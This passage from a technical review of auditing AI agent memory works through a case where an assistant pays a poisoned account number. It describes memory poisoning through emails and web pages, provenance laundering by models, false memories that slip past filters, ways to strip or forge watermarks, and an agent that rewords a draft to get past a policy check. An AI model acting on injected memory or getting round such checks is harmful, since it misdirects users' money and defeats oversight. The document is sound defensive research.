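This can make the simple influence score misleading. Suppose the reviewer removes an entry about the manager's time zone, which is unrelated to the payment, and replays the session once. The assistant has a 30% chance of paying correctly this time, which would give the time-zone entry the maximum score. If the reviewer tests five irrelevant entries this way, the chance that at least one gets the maximum score is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Adding up scores over many harmful events, as MemAudit does, averages out some of this noise, but the reviewer of a single payment has only one event. *Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner* (2026) warns that Shapley scores are subject to the same noise.

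The reviewer therefore has to run the session many times both with and without the memory entry. If the assistant pays 4471 in 7 of 10 runs with the entry and 4 of 10 without it, the difference is 0.3 with a standard error of about 0.21, so the entry may have had no effect. If the counts are 70 of 100 and 40 of 100, the standard error falls to about 0.07, and chance is no longer a reasonable explanation for the difference.

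Deleting a memory entry also changes the prompt in ways unrelated to the entry's meaning, such as making the prompt shorter. *ReplayRCA* (2026) deals with this kind of problem by comparing each change with a placebo at the same step. For memory, the placebo could be deleting an unrelated entry of similar length.

Another approach is to change one detail of an entry. In *ReplayLens*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave hosted models, including GPT-6 Astra, a record of several strategies' past scores and asked them to choose a strategy. Swapping the scores between strategies changed the models' choices, but moving each strategy and its score together elsewhere in the record did not. To allow for random variation, they called the model twice for each version and subtracted the disagreement between the two calls from the disagreement between versions. In the invoice case, the reviewer could replace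 4471 in the entry with an account number that appears nowhere else. If the assistant then pays the new account, it must have taken the number from that entry. This is stronger evidence than a payment that changes when the entry is removed.

### What a replay needs

To rerun the October session, the reviewer needs:

- The memory store as it stood just before the payment, not a later export.
- The set of entries the assistant retrieved. Since many systems don't save the assembled context window, the reviewer may have to run the search again on the old store, with the same search software.
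- The same model version, with the same system prompt and settings, including the temperature (which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words).
- Tools that answer as they did before. The invoice, the supplier's details and the account list should all have their October contents.

A reviewer who has the retrieved set must also decide what, if anything, should replace an entry they remove. If the assistant normally retrieves five entries and the reviewer deletes one from the store, the sixth-best match may take its place. The replay then shows what would have happened if the assistant had never stored the entry. Yang and colleagues instead keep the other four entries fixed and add nothing, which tests what effect the removed entry's text had in that particular prompt. Both tests are reasonable, but they can give different results, so the reviewer should report which one they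 used.

The tools are hard to replay because a replay must not send real money again. The usual solution is to replace each tool with a stand-in that returns the recorded result. But without the memory entry, the assistant may look up an account that it didn't look up in October, and the stand-in will have no recorded result to return. Shah leaves real tools with side effects out of scope and uses stand-ins in the demonstrations.

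The reviewer also has to remove the entry early enough in the session. Suppose the assistant retrieved the entry in its second step, wrote "I will pay into 4471" in its third, and made the payment in its fifth. If the reviewer keeps the first four steps as recorded and removes the entry only before the fifth, the number still appears in what the assistant wrote in step three, and the entry will seem to have had no influence. Shah makes a related point about a support agent that wrongly issued a refund, having decided to do so one step earlier.

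A copy that looks exact may still behave differently from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of a test environment in 24 different states. They used a fixed script in place of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment, where tools failed at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the computer's sequence of random numbers, and all the differences disappeared once the researchers saved it too.

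Agreement among replays therefore does not prove that they match what happened in October. The reviewer should first replay the session unchanged and compare the new transcript with the original. Comparing only the final results is not enough, because the script in the experiment retried failed calls and got the same final grade in every run, even when the runs had diverged.

### Models that vary or disappear

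Hosted models often give different outputs for the same input, even when the temperature is zero and the random seed (the starting point for the model's random choices) is fixed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a provider's servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different total, and occasionally a different word. The output can therefore depend on how many other customers were using the service at that moment, which nobody can recreate months later.

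These differences are usually small. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that outputs diverged at only a few positions across thousands of fixed-seed queries to OpenAI's service. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the effect is negligible for words the model gives a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between about 0.2 and 0.8. If the assistant was almost certain to write 4471, it will probably do so again. Replays are least stable in the middle range, which is also where a memory entry could most easily have changed the decision.

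In an agent, one different word can lead to a different tool call and change the rest of the session. Gruber and Hilgert warn forensic investigators that the same inputs may not leave the same traces. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tried to regenerate 56 calls from sessions with a hosted model, but 52 had already departed from the original path. None of the four they could fairly compare matched. On a system they controlled themselves, all 34 calls matched exactly. The hosted sample is tiny, and the researchers could not rule out that the service had ignored their random seed.

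Providers could make their models' outputs repeatable, but the models would run more slowly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes software from the company Thinking Machines Lab that makes a model's calculations independent of the batch. With this software, the small open model Qwen3-8B gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs, but throughput fell by about 61.5%. A newer project, LLM-42, enforces repeatability only for the requests that need it, which reduces the slowdown when few do. An operator would have to adopt such a system before the incident, because it can't recover the conditions of a session that ran on ordinary servers.

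Exact repetition would let a reviewer confirm that the replay matches the October session. The reviewer would still need many runs to measure the entry's influence, because a single run without the entry, even a repeatable one, is only one of the things the assistant might have done.

A replay shows less if the model is no longer available. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers may replace a model without changing its name. OpenAI offers a "system_fingerprint" field to help customers notice such changes, but none of the responses Pakhomov and Nijkamp received from their hosted model included one. If the provider has retired the October model, a replay on its successor shows only how the successor responds to the entry. The two may respond quite differently. Kwon found that the same hedged claim stopped some models from granting access but not others. If several models pay 4471 with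 the entry and none do without it, the reviewer has shown that the entry can cause such a payment, but not that it caused the one in October. With an openly available model, the reviewer can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the exact version.

### Influence does not reveal who planted the entry

These tests don't use any information about where an entry came from. If the assistant pays account 4471 in 70 of 100 replays with the entry and 5 of 100 without it, the reviewer can conclude that the entry made the payment much more likely, even if every record from August is gone.

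For the same reason, the result can't show who put the sentence about account 4471 in the store. The replays would give the same figures whichever of the three possible histories produced the sentence, so the reviewer has to go back to the records of how the assistant wrote it. The entry may not even be harmful in general. Yang and colleagues point out that an entry can spoil one task and be essential to another, so they hide harmful entries from the agent for a single query instead of deleting them.

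## What can be decided when logs are incomplete or missing?

A reviewer checking the August logs to see how the assistant wrote the entry about account 4471 may find that part of the log is missing, or that it never included the relevant detail. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues offer a way to tell which questions still have firm answers in that situation.

### Missing events and missing details

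A log can fail by leaving out an action altogether, or by including the action without the details needed to understand it. Nian and colleagues measure these failures separately. Let *S* be the set of actions that matter to the audit, such as payments, database queries and approvals, and let *R* be the actions in *S* for which at least one detail survives. Then

action coverage = |*R*| / |*S*|,

record fidelity = the average, over the actions in *R*, of (needed fields that survive / needed fields).

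Suppose the accounts assistant queried the supplier database 200 times in October. To reconstruct a query, a reviewer needs five fields: the time, the agent, the database, the query text and the data returned. The log has an entry for every query, but each entry contains only the first three fields. Coverage is therefore 200/200 = 1.0, and fidelity is 3/5 = 0.6. The reviewer can see that the assistant queried the database just before the payment, but not which supplier it looked up or which account number it received.

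Now suppose the log has all five fields for 20 of the queries and nothing for the other 180. Coverage is 0.1, but fidelity is 1.0 because it is averaged only over actions that left a record. A poor log could score very high on either measure alone.

Even together, the two numbers don't show which fields are missing or from which records. A log that keeps all five fields for half the queries and only the time for the other half also has a fidelity of 0.6, since (1.0 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6. The formula gives every field the same weight, so a payment record with four of its five fields scores 0.8 even if the missing field is the account number and the record therefore can't settle the supplier's complaint. A reviewer should list the missing fields by name as well as report the average.

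Coverage is harder to calculate than fidelity, because a reviewer who has only the log doesn't know how many actions are missing from it. The reviewer needs a second record to compare with the log, such as the bank's list of payments. METR had this problem with OpenAI's transcripts and used the agents' message board as the second record.

The framework also measures how much of the chain of responsibility survives in the records, from whatever carried out the action back to the person who asked for it. In the invoice case, the chain might run from the payment tool to a subagent, the assistant and then the manager. If the records identify the tool, the subagent and the manager but not the assistant, the framework counts only two links, because it stops at the first gap. This rule is sensible because nothing in those records connects the manager's request to the subagent that acted.

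### Complied, violated or undecidable

Nian and colleagues add a third verdict, undecidable, to the usual findings that a company followed a rule or broke it. Auditors use it when the record lacks something the rule depends on. The framework covers only rules that a program can check, such as "a payment needs prior approval", and not rules that take more judgement, such as "don't reveal information that could identify a customer".

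They then prove a short proposition. Let *F* be the fields that a rule requires, and let *G* be all the fields that survive in any record that could help decide it. A reviewer can reach a verdict of "complied" or "violated" only if every field in *F* is also in *G*. Otherwise the rule is undecidable. They acknowledge that this isn't a deep result, but it implies that the number of log entries makes no difference, which is easy to overlook.

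Suppose a company requires a manager's approval before each payment, and its log contains 10,000 payment calls. Each entry has the time, amount, payee, account and bank's response. The format has no field for approval, and no other record of approvals exists. The manager may have approved all of the payments or none of them, so the reviewer can't conclude that the company followed or broke the rule in any case, and more entries in the same format would not help.

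A reviewer should search for approvals elsewhere before reaching that verdict. If the manager approved payments by replying to the assistant, her replies may be in the transcripts, and *G* includes any field that survives in them.

The proposition identifies some undecidable rules, but it doesn't guarantee that the others can be decided. If just one of the 10,000 entries included an approval field, *G* would contain that field and the proposition would no longer apply, but the other 9,999 payments would still be undecidable. The reviewer therefore has to check the fields for each payment separately.

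The definition is also too strict for rules with several conditions. Suppose a rule says that a payment needs a manager's approval and must not exceed $10,000. The log records a $12,000 payment, but the approval field is missing. The payment breaks the rule whether or not the manager approved it, yet the definition makes the rule undecidable because of the missing field. Splitting it into two rules, one for approval and one for the amount, solves the problem.

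Whether a rule can be decided depends on the format of the log, so a company can find its undecidable rules before anything goes wrong. It only has to compare the fields each rule needs with the fields its software saves. If three of its eight rules need the approval field and the software doesn't save it, reviewers can decide at most five.

A company may seem to benefit from poor logs when the verdict is undecidable. A regulator could prevent this with a separate rule that every payment record must identify the approver. The same 10,000 entries would then contain 10,000 violations of that rule, even though nobody could tell whether the manager approved the payments.

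Nian and colleagues call a system auditable if it meets a minimum score on coverage, fidelity and several other measures, including how well it protects its records against changes. They offer no guidance on where to set those minimums, and they haven't yet used the framework for a complete audit of a deployed system. The scores are therefore more useful for finding gaps in a log than for certifying that the log is good enough.

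### When an event is absent from the log

Suppose the company does log approvals, and the reviewer finds none for the October payment. The assistant may have skipped the approval step, or the manager may have approved the payment while the logging software was down. The log is the same in both cases, so the reviewer can't tell from the log alone which happened, just as they can't tell from a memory entry alone which of two possible conversations it came from.

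Missing log entries can change the meaning of the actions around them. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that queries customer records and drafts an email. A policy check blocks the draft, the agent changes the text, a person approves the second attempt, and the agent sends it. If the log contains only the query and the sent email, a reviewer can't tell whether the email was a routine message or a way around the policy check.

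The framework measures such gaps by dividing a run into phases, such as planning, approval, retry and execution. It uses both the share of phases that the record covers and the total length of the missing ones. Both are needed because a log that covers nine of ten phases scores 0.9 whether the missing phase had one step or a thousand. But to calculate either, someone has to know which phases took place. The authors acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that the software failed to record. They suggest that software could mark the start and end of each phase, but leave the details as an open problem.

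Markers on the approval step alone wouldn't be enough, because a step that never ran leaves no markers. The software also has to write something when the step doesn't run. It could, for example, end each payment run with a closing line that lists the steps it went through. The reviewer could then draw these conclusions, assuming that nobody has edited the log:

| What the log contains | What the reviewer can conclude |
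|---|---|
| Start and end of the approval step, with a result | The step ran, and the result shows whether the manager approved |
| Start of the approval step but no end | The step began, and then either it failed or the software lost the rest |
| No approval markers, and a closing line that doesn't list approval | The step didn't run |
| No approval markers and no closing line | Undecidable |

Another party's records can also settle the question, especially if they come from a system that wouldn't fail at the same time. If the manager approves payments in an app run by another company, that company's log may contain the approval that the assistant's log lacks. If it contains her other approvals from that morning but not this one, that is fairly good evidence that she never gave it. The evidence would be much weaker if the app's log had no entries for that day.

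Combining records this way requires a detail that appears in both, such as a payment number or, in the Hugging Face case, the hostname of OpenAI's package server. A harder version, which Nian and colleagues list as an open problem, is how several companies that each hold part of the record could reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing all of it.

### Putting a limit on what could have happened

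A reviewer who can't reconstruct the missing events may still be able to show what an AI assistant could not have done. Suppose three days of logs are missing. The assistant's manager can pay suppliers and issue travel refunds, but she authorized the assistant only to pay suppliers, up to $5,000 a day, and the payment system enforces both restrictions. The reviewer can conclude that the assistant paid out at most $15,000 over those days and issued no travel refunds. If the bank confirms that no payments went out on the second day, the maximum falls to $10,000.

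*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) requires that an auditor be able to use any subset of the audit records to work out a set of possible behaviours that is certain to include what actually happened. Adding records should never make that set larger. In the proposed design, each record includes the full chain of delegation. An agent has only the authority that every link in the chain holds, so it can never have more than the agents above it. A reviewer with a single record could therefore use its chain to narrow down what the agent was able to do at that point.

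A reconstruction can satisfy this definition without being useful. One that always answered "the agent may have done anything" would qualify, because that answer includes what actually happened. The useful limits come from the permissions, and they hold only for actions that pass through the controls. A reviewer who relied on the intended limits of OpenAI's sandboxes, for example, would have ruled out the Hugging Face intrusion. Tallam argues informally for the design's guarantees and has tested only its core component, not a full system with a live agent.

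### Recognising an agent by its choice of words

Nian and colleagues point out that no later analysis can recover a detail that every record omitted and that left no trace anywhere else. Sometimes the agent's output contains a trace, and Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose putting one there deliberately. They consider a case where several agents write a text together and someone copies it into an email or a report without the logs or the agents' names. Their method, implicit execution tracing, lets an auditor work out which agent wrote which part.

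A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. Under implicit execution tracing, each agent has a secret key, which software uses to adjust these scores slightly:

1. The key and the preceding token determine a shuffled order of the vocabulary.
2. The key also determines a fixed pattern of small increases and decreases, which the software applies to the scores in that shuffled order.
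3. The model picks its next token from the adjusted scores.

An agent's key might make it slightly more likely to write "large" in one sentence and "big" in another. Readers are unlikely to notice, but an auditor who has the keys can check how strongly each one favoured the tokens in the text. Favoured tokens appear more often than chance would predict under the right key, while the increases and decreases roughly cancel out under any other. The auditor averages the scores over windows of 64 tokens, assigns each stretch to the agent with the highest score, and looks for the points where the highest-scoring agent changes.

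The averaging is necessary because each token carries very little information. In a simplified example, suppose a key favours half the vocabulary at each step, and an agent with that key picks a favoured token 60% of the time instead of 50%. In 256 tokens, the auditor expects about 154 favoured tokens instead of 128, a difference of just over three standard deviations. In ten tokens, the auditor expects six instead of five, with a standard deviation of about 1.6, so the difference is too small to count as evidence.

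### What the two accuracy figures measure

*Auditable Agents* quotes two results for this method close together. One is an accuracy of 0.818 to 0.867, and the other is 21.5% to 24.5% after the agents' identities were removed. The original paper shows that the figures come from different tests on different data, so the gap between them is not evidence that accuracy collapses without the names, though a reader could easily take it that way.

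The higher figure is the share of tokens that the method assigned to the right agent. Groups of four to six agents, arranged in a chain, a star or a tree and all running on Llama 3.1 8B, wrote texts together. The auditor had only the combined text and the keys, so the names were already missing in this test.

Without any mark, two language models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, attributed at most 32% of the tokens in the same texts to the right agent. But an older statistical method that compared each passage with a profile of each agent, also without the mark, got 73% to 77% right. Using the mark improved on that by 5 to 12 percentage points. A reviewer with reliable samples of each agent's writing might attribute much of a text correctly without a mark, at least when the agents have distinct roles.

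The lower figure measures how often a judge could name the agent responsible for a failure. Nian, Cao and colleagues used Who&When, a collection of transcripts from groups of agents that failed at a task. People had labelled the agent at fault in each transcript. The researchers removed the agents' names, used the marks to restore them, and had Llama 3.1 8B identify the agent at fault by three procedures.

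| Procedure | Marked text, names intact | Names removed, no mark | Names removed, then restored from the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole transcript at once | 54.2% | 4.2% | 24.5% |
| Go through it step by step | 33.1% | 0.0% | 21.5% |
| Repeatedly halve the search | 42.7% | 0.0% | 22.0% |

The fair comparison is between the first and last columns. When the names were lost and then restored from the marks, the judge lost between a third and just over half of its accuracy. Even with the names intact, it was wrong about half the time or more, because finding the cause of a failure is difficult and the judge was a small model from 2024.

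The results of 0% to 4% without a mark are weak evidence of how well the judge understood the failures. Once the names were removed, every agent in the transcript was called "Agent", so the judge had almost no way to give the right name. The comparison shows that the marks can restore names, but not that they helped the judge understand the failures better.

The mark survived modest changes to the text. In tests where the auditor knew where each agent's part began and ended, cutting a quarter of the text lowered token accuracy by 0.6%. Translating it into French and back lowered accuracy by 2.4%, and into Chinese and back by 5.3%. According to the paper, heavier rewriting gradually removes the mark. The tests didn't include deliberate attempts to remove or forge it. There was also no significant loss of accuracy on arithmetic and school maths problems, but with only 100 problems in each set,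 the tests could have missed a small one.

The method has two further drawbacks for questions about memory. An entry such as "Supplier invoices go to account 4471" is only about ten tokens long, far too short to identify a key. Even in a longer entry, the mark, like an author field, would identify only the agent that wrote it, not the source of the information. The method would be more useful for a long summary that one of several agents might have written.

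### A mark in the way a memory store grows

*MEMMARK* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a mark designed for agent memory. It is meant for cases where someone has leaked, copied or altered a memory store and the reviewer can't trust its author fields. The method hides the owner's mark in the choices the memory software makes as it writes.

Memory software often has several acceptable options when it chooses which old entry to update, which entries to link, or which wording to save. MemMark has the model propose four plausible options and give each a weight. It then uses a secret key to pick one, so that each option still comes up as often as its weight implies.

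For example, suppose the model suggests four wordings, A to D, with weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The software gives A the numbers 0 to 3, B the numbers 4 to 6, C the numbers 7 and 8, and D the number 9. Suppose the part of the hidden message that comes next is the number 2. The key and the context of this particular choice produce another number, say 6. The sum is 8, so the software saves wording C. (If the sum goes past 9, it starts again from 0.)

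A reviewer who has the key can recalculate the 6. Since the software chose C, the sum must have been 7 or 8, so the hidden number was 1 or 2. Each choice narrows down the message only a little, but the reviewer can recover all of it from many choices. To someone without the key, the wordings appear to have been picked at random according to their weights.

To check a choice, the reviewer also needs the options, the weights and the context. MemMark saves these next to the memory entries, along with a cryptographic fingerprint of each choice so that reviewers can detect later changes.

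### How well MemMark worked

Zhang and colleagues tested MemMark with three models and two memory systems, A-MEM and Graphiti, on the ten long conversations in LoCoMo. The hidden message was 40 bits long. A reviewer with the right key and a complete copy of the memory store recovered all 40 bits without an outside log. In the main result, a reviewer with a wrong key recovered 15%. The tampering tests imply wrong-key recovery of 15% to 35%, depending on the model and memory system, so the gap between right and wrong keys is still large but somewhat smaller than in the main result.

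The share of bits the reviewer recovered was roughly proportional to the share of the outside log that remained. The reviewer recovered 51% of the bits with half of the log and 8% with a tenth. The paper doesn't report how a wrong key performs on partial logs, so it is unclear whether 8% would be enough to identify the owner.

The mark had little effect on how well the agents answered questions about the conversations. The average score fell from 0.2816 to 0.2804, which combines a small gain on A-MEM with a drop of about 5% on Graphiti. In a separate test with one of the models, the share of relevant entries that A-MEM retrieved fell from 59.7% to 53.3%, which an operator might notice.

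The 40-bit message also takes roughly 840 choices to recover, because the researchers recovered about 0.048 bits per choice in the default setting. MemMark can therefore help show whose software produced a whole memory store, but the hidden message can't identify the writer of a single entry.

### When MemMark fails

What Zhang and colleagues call "snapshot-only" checking requires the saved options and weights as well as the text of the memories. If someone exports only the text, the reviewer has nothing to check the key against. A thief could therefore hide where a store came from by deleting the options and weights. The reviewer might then suspect that someone had removed the mark, but couldn't prove whose it was.

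The researchers tested nine kinds of tampering, each at three strengths. When they deleted records, the surviving ones still passed the check, and the software detected that others were missing. When they altered the content of records on A-MEM, average recovery fell from about 90% at the lowest strength to 47% at the highest, and in the worst case the right key did no better than a wrong one.

Some of these tests were milder than their names suggest. In the "paraphrase" test, the researchers added a label with the word "PARAPHRASE" to the saved context without rewording any memories. In the "compaction" test, they removed one of the options from the list instead of having a model merge several entries into one. Both tests show that the software can detect an altered record, but they provide little evidence about whether the mark would survive months of ordinary consolidation. Zhang and colleagues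 acknowledge that compaction, migration to another system and regular summarising need further study, and that they didn't cover every way an attacker might adapt.

The method also depends on keeping the key secret. Anyone who obtains it could imitate the owner's choices, although they would also need the separate signing key to produce a complete set of valid records.

The check could reveal an entry that someone inserted directly into the database, because that entry would have no valid record of a choice. But even a perfect result would leave the main question about account 4471 open. If the stranger's email led the company's own memory software to store the sentence, the software would have marked that choice as it marked all the others. Zhang and colleagues caution that a valid mark doesn't show that the content is true or safe.

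Both methods also work only if the company set them up before the incident. For implicit execution tracing, the company must be able to adjust the model's scores as the model writes, which customers of a hosted model usually can't do themselves, and someone must keep a register of the agents' keys. MemMark must already be part of the memory software when the software saves the entry. If the company had installed neither by August, a reviewer who arrives after the October payment has no mark to look for, and adding one then would reveal nothing about the entries already in the store.

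## What does recording the source at write time add?

Reviewers have to reconstruct where the account number came from because nobody recorded its source when the assistant saved it. The software around the model had this information at the time, because it had just fetched the email or received the manager's message. A write-time record is the provenance that this software saves with a new memory entry.

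### What the record should contain

The table shows a record for "Supplier invoices go to account 4471", filled in for each of the three possible histories.

| Field | The manager typed it | It came from an email | The agent merged two remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input channel | Manager's chat | Incoming mail, through the mail tool | Manager's chat |
| Source identifier | Message 212 | Email 88 | Message 212 |
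| Exact passage | "Supplier invoices go to account 4471" | "Supplier invoices go to account 4471" | "The new account is 4471" |
| Time saved | 11 August, 09:14 | 11 August, 09:14 | 11 August, 09:14 |
| Writing process | Consolidation step, with its model version | Consolidation step, with its model version | Consolidation step, with its model version |
| Transformation | Copied | Copied | Merged with an older entry |
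| Derived from | No earlier entry | No earlier entry | Entry 40, "Supplier invoices go to one account", from message 187 |
| Later revisions | Changed to 2208 on 3 November | Changed to 2208 on 3 November | Changed to 2208 on 3 November |

If the reviewer finds email 88 recorded as the source, and the record is correct, the sentence came from the stranger, even if the manager had typed the same instruction a week earlier. A product that saves only the time and the writing process would not help the reviewer tell the three histories apart, because both are the same in all three.

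In the merged history, the passages show that nobody wrote the stored sentence. But the passage "The new account is 4471" doesn't show that the manager meant the account for travel refunds, so the identifier has to lead to a saved copy of the whole message, preferably with the messages around it.

### Why the software has to fill in the fields

Language models are unreliable at recording the sources of the entries they create. DerivAudit found that the writers' own citations were often incomplete. The model also reads the attacker's text, so an email that begins "As your finance manager has instructed" might lead it to write "source: finance manager" in the entry. The code that fetched the email can instead record the mail channel as the source without reading the text.

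Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, makes this a strict rule for a personal assistant that talks to its owner and to other people:

1. When a message comes in, the code for that channel creates an identifier from a fixed copy of the message.
2. When a model summarises or merges material, code notes which records the model received and attaches their identifiers to the result.
3. If the result has a source missing or one too many, the software withholds or quarantines it.

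The model may write the content of an entry, but it never creates, selects or changes an identifier.

Liu's system controls access to each entry by recording who was present when the assistant learned it. The assistant uses the entry only in conversations where everyone is on that list. In a test with 10,000 computer-generated histories, two versions of the system assembled 200,000 contexts, and none contained a forbidden entry. An ordinary search without this check put forbidden entries into 82% of its contexts. It also found fewer of the facts it was allowed to use (67.4% compared with 97.2%), because forbidden entries took up space in the results.

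These results concern confidentiality, not how accurately the system records origins. The rule excludes forbidden entries by design, as Liu acknowledges, and the generated histories came with known participants. The test does show that labels assigned by code can stay attached through saving and retrieval in two separately built stores. Liu also put 71 faults into the software, drawn from a list that includes letting a model rewrite a source identifier, and the tests detected all 71.

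### When the source list is too long to help

Code can record which messages the model received, but not which of them it used. Mem0's extraction step, for example, receives about a dozen items at once. If the manager's message and the stranger's email were both among them, an accurate record would list both, and the reviewer still couldn't tell which one the entry came from.

The simplest remedy is for the software to process incoming mail separately from the manager's messages, so that no single model call receives both. Liu's design allows a similar separation, with one entry for each audience instead of a combined one.

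The software can also have the model quote the passage it relied on, and then check that those words occur in one of the inputs. The check rules out an invented quotation, but the model still chooses the passage and may choose the wrong one. The record should therefore keep the quoted passage separate from the list that code compiled. A reviewer can start with the passage and go to the full list if the passage turns out to be wrong.

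### Trust as a property of the channel

Memory software can also add a trust level to the record. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) describes how Aegis, a memory product from the author's own company, assigns these levels. Messages from the user get a fairly high level, while web pages, tool results and text from other agents count as untrusted. A program that writes to the memory can claim a lower level than its own but never a higher one.

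The software can assign these levels without anyone deciding whether a statement is true, because the levels depend only on the channel. A correct label is therefore no evidence of truth, since the manager can give the wrong account number when a web page has the right one.

Karunanidhi tested how much damage false statements can do even when the labels are correct. The attack added 360 false memories, about 1.2% of the store, to the histories behind 120 questions. They read like ordinary chat. In one, the assistant tells the user that she has 15 Spotify playlists, when she has 20. The agent's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. Aegis's screening of new memories for dangerous content caught 83.2% of hidden instructions in another test, but it stopped none of the 360 false memories, because a false statement in plain words contains nothing such a filter can detect.

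All 360 had the correct label, "untrusted", so Aegis could at least rank them lower. Leaving aside some smaller terms, it gives each memory the score

*w*ₛ × similarity + *w*ₜ × trust,

where trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversation and 0 for untrusted text. With the default weights of 0.60 and 0.15, an untrusted memory starts 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105 points behind. It can make that up by being 0.105 / 0.60 = 0.175 closer to the wording of the question. The false memories reused the wording of the questions and gained 0.32, so the default weights made almost no difference (31.7% correct).

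With weights of 0.45 and 0.35, an untrusted memory has to be 0.54 closer, which few can be. Accuracy under attack rose to 47.5%. But when Karunanidhi removed the false memories and labelled those containing the right answers as untrusted, the same weights cut accuracy from 85.8% to 4.2%, because the agent no longer retrieved any of the answers.

A reviewer can make better use of the label by using it to choose which entries to check first. In a further test, 18.7% of the store was harmless text from untrusted channels. A reviewer who checked only untrusted entries would have read about a fifth of the store and found every false memory. But only about 6% of those entries were false, so the label alone would have been a poor reason to reject one.

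### How often rewriting hides an outside source

Provenance laundering is rewriting that makes content from a low-trust source look like established fact or the user's own history. Xu and colleagues give the example of a web page that tells agents to "resume workflow PM-A011" when setting up a monitor. A model may store this as a workflow that the user follows, and weeks later the agent retrieves it and acts on it as if it were the user's habit.

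To measure how often this happens, they had six models write memories from such material, with instructions that didn't mention sources. They used 30 malicious cases of their own and 96 adapted from AgentDojo, a set of tests in which agents use banking, travel, Slack and office tools. The table shows how often the models laundered the outside content and how often this led to the unauthorised action.

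| Model that wrote the memories | Own cases: laundered | Own cases: action taken | AgentDojo: laundered | AgentDojo: action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 86.7% | 26.7% | 95.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.7% | 86.7% | 99.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 56.7% | 100% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 93.3% | 100% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 90.0% | 80.0% | 96.9% | 5.2% |

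Every model dropped the source of most of the outside content, but the share of harmful actions varied widely. An operator who counted only harmful actions in the AgentDojo cases might think the memory store was mostly sound, although nearly every outside entry had lost its source. These models are small and date from 2023 and 2024. The newer models that Zhan and colleagues tested did better, so current products probably do too.

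### The least-trusted-source rule

Xu and colleagues propose a memory firewall that stores six things for each memory: its text, its source, its trust level, the history of its transformations, its risk labels, and a flag showing whether it derives from outside material. The model writes only the text, and the platform fills in the rest from its own event logs.

There are six trust levels. From lowest to highest, they are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. Let *q* be a single claim in a memory, such as an account number, and let supp(*q*) be the set of sources that support it. Then

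authority(*q*) ≤ the lowest authority of any source in supp(*q*).

A claim has no more authority than its least trusted source, no matter how the model rewrites it. Only a confirmation that the platform has recorded can raise that authority, and only for the same user, target, type of action and scope.

Before the agent uses a tool, ordinary program code compares the claim's authority with the level the action requires. Looking something up requires "external", and opening a saved workflow requires "user history". Payments, messages, deletions and password changes require "user-confirmed".

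Suppose the manager says in chat, "We pay Northgate on the first of the month", and the assistant reads on a web page that Northgate's account is 4471. The consolidation step combines the two into one memory: "Pay Northgate on the first of the month into account 4471."

| Claim | Source | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Northgate gets paid on the first of the month | Manager's remark | User history |
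| Northgate's account is 4471 | Web page | External |

On 1 November the assistant can open the saved workflow for paying Northgate, because that step relies only on the manager's remark. It can't send the money, because the account number came from a web page and has only "external" authority. If the manager confirms account 4471 for this payment, the platform records her confirmation and the payment goes through. With a single label for the whole memory, the software would have had to either downgrade the manager's remark or treat the account number as if it came from her.

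The rule is conservative. If the manager and the web page had both given the number 4471, the claim would still have only "external" authority until she confirmed it. A reviewer who saw only the trust level would wrongly conclude that the number had come from outsiders alone, so the record should also list the sources.

### How the firewall performed

Xu and colleagues ran one of the larger tests, using 726 cases based on recorded agent runs. The action was unauthorised in 629 cases, and the user had confirmed it in the other 97. They added 20 irrelevant memories to each case and let the agent retrieve 20 memories.

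| Defence | Unauthorised actions carried out | Confirmed actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Filter for suspicious content | 51.8% | 77.3% |
| Infer the source from the text, strict version | 0% | 0% |
| Infer the source from the text, permissive version | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| Firewall with recorded sources | 0% | 99.0% |

Inferring the source from the text failed under both settings. The strict setting blocked everything, and the permissive one let nearly every attack through. A reviewer with an unlabelled entry has the same problem, because they also have to infer its source from the text.

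The firewall's 0% attack success rate is limited evidence of its effectiveness, because a case counted as an attack only if the user had not confirmed the action, and the firewall blocks high-risk actions for which it finds no confirmation. If the labels were correct, an attack could succeed only through an error in the code. The more informative result is that the firewall allowed 99.0% of the confirmed actions, while a version without source records blocked all of them.

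Xu and colleagues also asked the model to mention sources in the text of the memory, with no check before the agent acted. On their own cases, the agent still carried out 96.7% of the unauthorised actions when Qwen2.5 3B wrote the memories, and 100% when Llama 3 8B did. A note about the source might still help a human reader.

### When the labels are wrong

The firewall depends on correct labels, so the researchers tested it by damaging some of them. When 20% of the source labels were missing, no attack succeeded, but the share of confirmed actions that went ahead fell to 81.4%. Forging 10% of the confirmations let 8.8% of the attacks through, and mislabelling 10% of the actions as harmless lookups let 11.2% through.

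Changing 10% of the source labels from "external" to "user history" let no attacks through, because risky actions require confirmation regardless of the label. But the mislabeling would lead a reviewer to attribute a stranger's statement to the user, which would be one of the worst errors a reviewer could make. A memory system can therefore pass a security test even if its labels are too unreliable for an audit.

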